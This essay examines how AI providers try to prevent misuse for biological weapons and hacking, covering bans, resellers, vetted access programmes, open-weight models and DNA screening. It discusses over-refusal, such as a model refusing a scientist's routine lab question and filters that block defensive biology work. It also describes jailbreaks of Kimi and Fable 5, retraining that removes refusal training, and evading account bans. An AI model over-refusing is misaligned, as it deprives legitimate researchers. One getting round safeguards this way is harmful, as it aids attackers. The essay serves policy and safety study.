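When a provider finds misuse, it usually bans the account, but a determined user opens another. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days. The largest example in Anthropic's report involves copying models rather than weapons. Anthropic says that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. It says that when it banned nearly 5,000 of their accounts, these people quickly moved their traffic to a second group of accounts. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can remove them together.

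Bans may still discourage people with less money and patience. A lone attacker who has to find a new identity and payment card after every ban will make slower progress than a company with thousands of spare accounts, and each new account is another chance to get caught.

A person who loses access to one model can also go to another company, so providers warn each other, as Anthropic did about the virologists' platform. University of Cambridge research published in July 2026, summarised by the Irish Times, found that militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and tools from the Chinese company DeepSeek for purposes that included designing explosive devices. If a group spreads a project over five services, each provider may see only a part that looks harmless.

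A warning helps only if the company that receives it acts on it. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because of its safeguards. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says they switched because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### Resellers and missing records

Most account checks rely on the person who opened an account being the person using it, which is not the case when a reseller sells access to other people. A provider that reviews a reseller's account sees a mix of unrelated conversations, and any identity check was applied to someone other than the user.

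The people behind an account may not know which model they are using. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought Kimi was answering. One of them, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, asked for an analysis of camera footage that tracked a single person. The account details were useless in that case, and Anthropic learned what it did from the text of the requests.

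Criminals also steal access from legitimate customers. In one hacking case Anthropic reported, they spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a company's stolen API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software. If the stolen key belonged to a vetted laboratory, the thief would also get access to the less restricted model.

Zero data retention prevents anyone from going back to read a month of exchanges together, although a filter can still check each exchange as it happens. The virologists kept their access to Claude through a zero-retention arrangement even after the ban.

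Anthropic now describes keeping some data as necessary for offering advanced biology safely. In the same month, it said that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. These policies conflict less because Fable blocks most professional biology anyway, and the zero-retention option was meant to be temporary. From autumn 2026, Anthropic planned to introduce a system that stores the data in cloud space controlled entirely by the customer. That should suit a hospital that can't hand over patients' details. It is less clear how well it would work against a dishonest customer, who might be able to delete the records or refuse to produce them.

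### The biology programmes in late 2026

OpenAI offers several kinds of trusted access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is its application form for organisations that want to use its main models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching. The terms refer to channels for reporting misconduct, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for misuse by insiders. A customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects that someone has misused its access or gained it without permission.

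These terms address the risk that a trustworthy institution has one untrustworthy employee. OpenAI will know much less about a laboratory's staff than their manager does, so it makes sense to involve the manager. But the arrangement relies on an institution to report its own failures, and a state programme that had lied on the form would be very unlikely to do so.

OpenAI has a separate model for biology and drug discovery, which it announced in April in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In a test that involved predicting the function of RNA sequences, the best of the model's ten attempts ranked above 95% of human experts' past scores. Users must belong to an organisation that does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, has controls against misuse, and limits access to approved people. OpenAI restricted the model to business customers in the United States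 until 11 September, when it opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. Since May it has also run a version for biodefence, which *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes as a way to give advanced tools to trusted developers and government partners.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives the clearest description of what vetted users gain. The program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Its models may give these users more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but they still block help with turning something into a weapon. OpenAI also continues to monitor the users for abuse.

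Anthropic opened its programme later. On 27 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, it still restricted biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, even if they qualified for its new plan for scientists. That plan was for heads of laboratories at universities and non-profit institutes, who could add their staff. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, which gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with safeguards that allow more biology. The newest Mythos model is available to vetted organisations through such programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

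According to the Hindustan Times, Google DeepMind also has a trusted access programme and wants to extend this kind of access to Gemini and its specialised science models as part of its work with Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab.

### Who is left out

These vetted access programmes are mostly built for organisations. A retired virologist or a self-employed bioinformatician has no institution to vouch for them, and a start-up with two employees can't easily appoint one to monitor the other's use. The companies can reply that they are able to check an institution's controls but not a stranger's good character, and that people without special access still have capable models. Both replies are fair, but they don't help someone with a legitimate question on a blocked subject.

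Even scientists who would probably qualify can find the system a nuisance. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a question about breaking open human cells from Joshua Quick of the University of Birmingham. According to bede.im, the refusal cost half as much as a complete answer from a DeepSeek model. Few people will complete an application and wait for approval to ask one question if a free model will answer it immediately.

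Foreign scientists have a stronger complaint, because they can't get past a block on their country, whatever evidence they provide about their work. Some of them may be closest to the outbreaks. But the companies have a serious reason for caution. Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment, in which US intelligence agencies say that several states probably still run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. An American company can't easily inspect a laboratory in such a state or trust its paperwork. Still, blocking a whole country is crude, because it excludes paediatricians along with weapons scientists, whose government can pay a reseller for access.

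Vetting also requires scientists to reveal more about themselves and their unpublished work, and monitoring exposes that work for longer. A drug company may reasonably worry about a leak. But a blocked researcher who turns to an unofficial reseller may reveal more than the official programme would have asked for, because some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had trained its models on transcripts bought from such resellers.

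The companies' weakest answer is to the objection that they decide who gets to do advanced research. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. Anthropic may also come to compete with the people it vets. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a September 2026 Reuters report in Business Standard, says the company has built its own laboratory and intends to run drug programmes, though a spokesperson said the laboratory wasn't specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic says it will concentrate on diseases that other companies find unprofitable, which would reduce the conflict of interest.

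There is no evidence that either company has turned down an applicant to protect its own business. Several companies offer such programmes, so a rejected scientist can apply to another. Someone has to decide who gets the help, since the alternative is to give it to everyone or no one. But rejected applicants would have more reason to trust the decision if the companies published their rejection rates and let someone independent hear appeals. Anthropic's programme has some outside involvement, from the US government, though this may not reassure foreign scientists.

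### When to tell the police

Vetting and bans control access to a model, but they do nothing about a person who has already decided to kill someone. OpenAI says it notifies the authorities when there is an imminent and credible risk to others. Anthropic says it would report users who were obviously malicious, but that most cases aren't so clear. It told government authorities about the virologists' platform and about the Iran-linked user who tracked American naval forces. Giving a government intelligence about a network is different from giving the police a customer's name, and the companies' policies leave them a lot of discretion.

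The closest thing to a reporting rate comes from the Wall Street Journal's investigation. According to CybersecAsia, OpenAI banned hundreds of users for asking about biological weapons and poisons and reported none of them. That rate of zero can't be applied to OpenAI's users in general, and it doesn't show how many of the banned users should have been reported.

The case for reporting users to the police more often is that the police can check things a provider can't, such as whether someone has bought ingredients, threatened a neighbour or been violent before. A ban without a report may make matters worse, because it warns the user and ends the only monitoring of the plan. The user can then open an account with another company that knows nothing about them.

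OpenAI's requirement that the danger be imminent also works poorly for weapons, because they take time to make. If prosecutors are right, Guy Edward Bartkus did his chatbot research almost four months before the Palm Springs bombing. A provider that waits until an attack seems only days away could miss most of the time in which the police might prevent it.

Most people who ask about poisons probably don't intend to poison anyone. Suppose 500 people ask and five of them intend harm. If the provider reported them all, the police would investigate 99 harmless people for every dangerous one, and might have less time for the five. A visit from counter-terrorism officers can be frightening and damaging for a novelist or a teenager. Users also live all over the world, and some police forces would treat a report very differently from others.

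People who expect their questions to reach the police may also switch to a model that runs on their own computer. The police would then miss the most careful suspects. The prospect of being reported would also discourage people who want to talk to a chatbot about violent thoughts instead of acting on them.

These objections are strong against reporting everyone who asks a dangerous question, but much weaker against a modest change. A provider could stop requiring that a threat be imminent and report a user who states an intention to kill and seeks the means, after a trained person has read the whole conversation. Very few novelists or worried parents would meet that test. The ChatGPT user who got instructions for a poison and then spoke of killing their parents would have met it, and the police could have found out whether the user was joking.

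## Open-weight models and barriers outside the model

A provider can only filter, ban or report people who use its own service. If ChatGPT refuses a request, the user can try another company's chatbot or download an open-weight model that no company monitors. One argument against strict safeguards is therefore that guarding one public model achieves little if another will answer the same question.

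For the argument to work, three things have to be true:

1. Another model has weaker safeguards and similar ability.
2. The person who wants a weapon can find that model and run it.
3. The model is good enough for what the person wants to do.

Open-weight models are easy to find, and running one doesn't necessarily take an expensive computer, because hosting companies will run it for a customer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post comparing open and closed models, mentions that testers may choose hosts with zero data retention to keep their questions private. An attacker could use such a host for the same reason.

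Even if all three things are true, the safeguards may do some good. A refusal slows the person down, which might be enough to stop someone who is acting on impulse. It does little against an organised group, which could reroute refused questions automatically, as the virologists' platform did. Safeguards also help a provider detect would-be attackers. Many of them will probably try a famous chatbot first, and a blocked question can start an investigation. Safeguards also keep the person from getting help from the strongest models, which matters if the other models available are much worse.

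The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If every company decides that a rival will answer anyway, they will all drop their safeguards, and there will be plenty of unguarded models.

### The Kimi jailbreak

Moonshot's Kimi models are an obvious alternative to American models with safeguards. In July 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm and got advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), bdnews24's account of a BBC report, quotes Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, as saying that once jailbroken, Kimi gave advice on other "nefarious" subjects without being asked and became "inventive and creative".

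Unprompted suggestions could be useful to a beginner, who often doesn't know what to ask. But according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, the researchers did not establish whether the advice would work. Their test is good evidence that people can defeat Kimi's safeguards, but it doesn't show that Kimi gives uplift.

Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, but says it heard nothing until September, after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment. Mindgard published its findings in a blog post on 12 September. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was conducting an internal review and was talking to Mindgard. It also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests. That may well be true of direct requests, but Mindgard used a jailbreak.

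Moonshot's silence was careless, though OpenAI also seemed slow to fix the fault that NBC News reported to it in 2025.

A quick reply from Moonshot would have helped only people who use the company's own service. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to a joint assessment by British and American government testers, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). Mindgard sent its first email on 27 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights. Moonshot can't repair copies that other people have downloaded, and those people don't need Mindgard's jailbreak because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

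Mindgard also believed that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the computers that run the model and connect to the internet from them. This is a danger for whoever hosts the model. Someone who runs Kimi on their own machine can already do both.

### Four months behind, on average

A guarded model's safeguards deny an attacker more when open-weight models are further behind it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose weights are not released, by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

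The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking and about seven months in a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as measured by public tests. If that correction applied to Epoch's May figure, the lag would be nearly eight months. But the same post warns that some hosting companies may run open models badly, which would make them look worse than they are.

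None of these figures is for biology, and there are good reasons to expect the gap there to be different. A model's knowledge of biology depends on its training data, so a model from a company that concentrates on programming could be further behind in virology than its overall score suggests. A model trained on a lot of scientific papers could do better. Even the comparison between the same two models can vary a lot from task to task. Kimi K3 did far worse than Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's simulated drone tests, but Joshua Quick preferred Kimi K3's answer when he asked his laboratory question.

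The index also measures what a model can do, which may be more than it will do for a member of the public. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, so on those tasks someone without vetted access gets either an answer from a weaker Claude model or a refusal. An open-weight model could be months behind Fable in ability and still give this person the best help available, whether they are an honest biologist or an attacker.

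A lag of months also means that safeguards on closed models can keep a capability from people only temporarily. Anthropic has used its stronger weapons safeguards since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If open-weight models were a full year behind in biology, they would have matched that model by May 2026. The safeguards would then have delayed access by about a year, which is useful if governments and companies spend that time building defences that don't depend on the model.

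### Why filters and bans stop at the download

The filters on a service such as Claude.ai run on the provider's computers, so a person who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. The developer can't cut that person off by banning an account, because a downloaded model doesn't need one, and it has no logs of how the person uses the model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted on its own service between December 2025 and August 2026. Moonshot couldn't write a similar report about people who run Kimi on their own computers.

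The refusal training comes with the weights, and researchers have tried to make it permanent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training can consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps or fewer. Each step adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples, so a few hundred steps is very little work. The dangerous knowledge is still in the model, so the attacker only has to make the model willing to use it.

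### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to prevent models from learning about dual-use biology at all. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They gave some models the full training data and filtered out documents about dual-use biology before training the others.

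The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents had fewer and were kept without further checks. A small classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

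The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge related to biological threats. The original test was easy to game. A program that always picked the longest of the four answers got 46% right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model scored each answer separately without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

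The researchers then attacked their own models by retraining them on text about the missing subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it deals with a dangerous subject. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, even though nobody was trying to restore the dangerous knowledge. The same retraining had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

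This is the most promising defence for open-weight models, but 10,000 steps isn't many for a determined attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. They used a test and a collection of 24,453 documents that had together cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and the material was fairly harmless. A collection that taught someone to make a weapon would probably take more expertise to produce. However, only one group has to do this work, because everyone else can download the retrained model if that group posts it online.

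An attacker can also leave the weights alone and supply the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given each question with its summary. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the summaries, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

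O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the right paper doesn't need the model much. That is too optimistic about beginners, who may find the paper but not understand it. A model that can explain the paper and apply it to their problem gives them help that a search engine can't.

This weakness could be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave the dangerous material out of the model and keep it in a separate database, which the model would access only for trusted users. Anyone else who jailbroke the model would then have much less to extract.

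O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models false information about biological threats. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often increased the models' scores on the test. They suspect that even false text about biology helped the models guess the answers. Filtering seems to work for facts but not for bad behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to obey from almost anywhere.

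All this evidence comes from models far weaker than Kimi K3. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model got half the questions right on the standard biological-threat test, and they never taught the models to hold a conversation. An experiment by Lee and colleagues, published the same year, reached similar conclusions with even smaller models, of up to 500 million parameters, but tested only 500 steps of retraining. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

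It's also unclear how much a filtered model would frustrate scientists. O'Brien and colleagues checked that their models still knew school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the dangerous material. A virologist would probably notice that the filtered models knew less. Several large developers said in 2025 that they filter their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

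### AI tools made for biology

Biological AI tools, like chatbots, could help someone make a biological weapon. These tools learn from data such as protein and DNA sequences, and scientists use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to design a new one. They have far fewer safeguards than chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any.

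The figure comes from Epoch AI. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, which the safety report cites, describes a collection of "over 360 models" and reports that "fewer than 3%" had safeguards such as data filtering, refusals or limits on access. The most capable tools tended to have more safeguards.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* gives almost the same result for a larger set of 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 3.2% had any documented safeguard. More than half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose language models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Excluding these language models, the share was 1.4%, or fewer than 20 models.

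This may be a slight undercount. Epoch AI used a language model to find safeguards in the papers that describe the tools, then checked by hand every safeguard the model found. This check would catch safeguards the model had reported by mistake, but not ones it had missed.

The other 98.6% aren't necessarily dangerous, and many probably don't need safeguards. About half of the models in the collection design proteins or small molecules, often for medicines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes more useful figures from a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. The study found that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of these were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools is both risky and freely available.

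Some developers filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and for the open-weight version of the protein model ESM3 excluded certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. Epoch AI points out that people can restore the missing ability by retraining the model on the right data, a limitation that filtered chatbots share.

Until recently, these tools were hard for non-specialists to use, which probably gave some protection. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent built on a general-purpose model could choose the right tool, operate it and explain the result. A less skilled person could then use a specialist's tool, even if the general-purpose model lacks the tool's abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is little research on how much easier such agents make the tools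 to use, and the effect on overall risk is unclear.

To turn an AI design into a weapon, somebody also has to make it and test it in a laboratory, because many AI designs don't work. Researchers have used a biological model to design a substantially altered virus, but that virus infects bacteria, not people.

### Screening DNA orders

A jailbroken or downloaded model can supply information, but someone who wants to make a modified virus also needs genetic material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes synthetic DNA, which companies make to order, as probably the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen. Using synthetic DNA also removes the need for an infectious sample. DNA screening checks orders before companies fill them, to keep malicious customers from getting the material for a biological weapon.

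DNA suppliers screen the order itself, so it doesn't matter whether the customer used Claude, an unguarded copy of Kimi or a textbook. This is a great advantage over a chatbot's filter, which protects only one company's service. Screening has a similar weakness if some suppliers don't do it, since a customer turned away by one can try another. But making DNA is harder than copying a file, so a government has a better chance of reaching every supplier than of finding every copy of a model.

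Screening DNA orders makes a jailbreak much less valuable. Suppose a jailbreak gives ten more people a workable plan for a weapon, and they all try to order the DNA. If screening stops 90% of them, one person gets the material. Without screening, all ten would get it.

This example assumes that the model can't help anyone get past screening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that general-purpose models can also provide guidance on overcoming regulatory obstacles. If such guidance meant that screening stopped 80% of orders instead of 90%, four of the 20 people would get the DNA. A chatbot's safeguards are therefore still useful where screening exists, and questions about how to evade screening are among the most important for a model to refuse.

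The biological AI tools could also make screening harder. Some can generate modified designs for known toxins. A check that only compared orders with a list of known toxins might miss these versions, though they might also not work.

DNA screening can't stop people who already have the material they need or can make it themselves. The bird-flu researcher's group probably had samples of the virus, and a state laboratory may be able to make its own DNA. Like most chatbot safeguards, screening is likely to be most effective against a lone attacker with few resources.

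### Controls on materials and disease surveillance

Controls on other materials also work no matter which model gave the advice. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that getting equipment and regulated materials is still a serious obstacle for novices. The difficulty depends on the weapon. Fissile material is extremely hard to get, but Matthew Livelsberger needed only fireworks for the explosion in his Cybertruck. Models can also help people evade these controls, as Claude did for the procurement manager in Moscow.

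Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey doubts that international regulation can keep up with AI, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*. He and Mindgard's Garraghan both want more effort to go into identifying and prosecuting people who misuse it. Purchase records matter more when a suspect used a downloaded model, because no provider has chat logs or can alert the police. An unusual order for chemicals or equipment may then be the first sign of a plot that anyone could notice.

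Disease surveillance doesn't prevent an attack, but if other barriers fail, it can give health authorities more time to respond before an infection spreads widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to extend surveillance to better detect new threats and deliberate attacks. It also recommends reducing the spread of disease indoors, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and improving laboratory safety and security. These measures offer much less protection against toxins and none against bombs, but they also protect people from natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so they would be worth paying for even if no chatbot ever helped an attacker.

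According to the safety report, AI that helps detect pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs will probably be an important part of the defence because current safeguards are limited. The people who do this work ask many of the questions that biology filters block, so a developer whose filters block too much may weaken the defences that are needed when those filters fail.

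## How serious a jailbreak is and who decides

No safeguard stops every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a mathematical proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Someone therefore has to judge which failures need fixing at once and which would justify taking a model away from the public.

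That same month, the US government and Anthropic reached opposite judgements about one jailbreak, and everyone lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. In this dispute, which was about hacking rather than biology, the US used export controls to restrict an AI model for the first time. The dispute is therefore the best available guide to what might happen after a biological jailbreak.

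### Three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute, who wrote on launch day that within a few hours his team had developed a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards for single malicious questions. After two more days, the team had sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack.

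Researchers at Amazon found another bypass, which got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the Treasury secretary about it. According to David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model, and he declined.

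On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Willison (2026) reports in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that he ran a script to see when Fable 5 would stop answering, and lost access at 9:59 pm.

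Foreign governments objected. SiliconANGLE reports that the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access to the model overnight in the middle of important research. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

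### Was it serious?

The officials' worry is understandable because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a set of safeguards, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If the safeguards failed, any member of the public could have that ability. Regan (2026) reports in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* that, ten days after the directive, the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries warned that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defences were only months away.

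Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said that the government had provided only verbal evidence of it. It argued that if regulators withdrew every model with such a flaw, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

Anthropic later tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

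This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers hadn't obtained anything new, but weaker evidence that nobody could use the technique to do so. A method that gets Fable 5 to look for easy flaws might also get it to look for difficult ones that other models miss, and Anthropic doesn't describe any tests on harder targets in its account. In its first statement, the company also mentioned only a few minor, known vulnerabilities and left out the exploit code. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit development, so a safeguard had clearly failed in that one case, even if the result was harmless.

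The government's response was hard to reconcile with its treatment of other models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that in April British testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Nobody applied export controls to GPT-5.5. The difference could be justified, since a narrow jailbreak of a very capable hacking model may be more dangerous than a universal jailbreak of a weaker model, but the government doesn't seem to have published any such comparison.

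Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier over limits on military use of its models, and the company was suing. In a news report that Willison quoted during the suspension, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might simply be an "attitude fix". Attitude is a poor basis for deciding whether the public can use a product.

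By September, much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get was available in ordinary use of Fable 5.1, though the model still wouldn't write exploits.

### Five levels of severity

Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian summary of POLITICO's reporting, says the US government and Anthropic agreed during their talks that the government had no clear tools for assessing such incidents. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it worked on with its Glasswing partners. The scale resembles CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

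Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak gives expert-level help or makes experts much faster |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
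| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | Anyone can find it |

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. The assessor can't lower the final level but can raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

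*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples: a publicly shared prompt that disables the safeguards for many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and a bypass that yields only a harmless example from common tutorials, rated CJS-0. A universal jailbreak that a trusted tester found after months of work would score lower than the public one because it gets no points for discoverability. A narrow jailbreak gets few or no points for breadth, but could still reach a middling level if it gave attackers something new and was easy to use.

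Amazon's bypass would presumably be rated CJS-0, because Anthropic found no capability gain. That rating would suit Anthropic, which wrote the scale, though an independent assessor might well agree with it.

The score also depends on the date. Log4Shell was a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic would have given a high score to a jailbreak used to find it before anyone else. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

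In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published its own draft, which is very similar to Anthropic's and also covers only cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores four criteria from zero to three, and the top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one with no safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the draft before then. Kumari, in *Explained*, notes that the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic, so this version has a better chance of becoming a common standard.

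### What would have to change for biology

Capability gain would be the hardest criterion to adapt. Anthropic could check Amazon's findings by giving other models the same tasks. Developers can also measure entire attacks in simulation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which the ordinary safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 stopped all 50 attempts at multistage hacking tasks at the first prompt. With Anthropic's safeguards for approved attack testers, the model completed 34 of the 50.

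Nobody can safely run the full equivalent test for a biological weapon. Specialists would have to read the jailbroken answers and estimate how much the answers would help an attacker. They can disagree, as Google's biologists and Kevin Esvelt did about the same Gemini conversations. A laboratory trial with a harmless substitute would take months, which is too slow when a jailbreak may already be circulating.

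A moving baseline is also less reassuring in biology. Instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen can remain dangerous long after they become public, whereas a software maker can usually fix a public flaw and users can install the fix. If one careless developer's model gave such instructions to anybody who asked, a jailbreak that got them from another company's model might score zero for capability gain. That score would accurately measure what the jailbreak added, but it would hide how much the total risk had grown. OpenAI partly avoids this by comparing its models' biological help with the tools available in 2021. In June 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) still called the choice of baseline an open question.

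Breadth can mislead too, because a trained team may lack only one piece of knowledge, which a narrow jailbreak could supply. A scale for biology should therefore measure whether a jailbreak gives a particular kind of attacker the step they are missing. A low discoverability score shouldn't be very reassuring either, because a capable group could find the jailbreak without anyone publishing it.

Other differences would lower the score. A model can write and run a cyberattack, whereas a person with a biological recipe still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Anthropic's criterion for ease of weaponisation mostly measures the skill someone needs with language models, but for biology it would have to measure the laboratory skill they need.

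CNAS proposes four slightly different criteria, two of which would suit biology better. One is how dangerous the resulting content is. The other is whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a whole conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. That distinction would have helped in describing Klempner's 54-page conversation.

A biological jailbreak would also need a different response from a hacking one. The developer can retrain its classifier after either. Software companies can also repair the flaws that the model revealed in a hacking jailbreak, but the developer can't take back a biological answer or recall a virus. Because the possible harm is so large and permanent, it makes sense to act on weaker evidence in the biological case.

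Anthropic could block almost all biology for a few days while specialists examined a jailbreak report, instead of withdrawing the whole model. It launched Fable 5 with the same restriction.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe, including American ones. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

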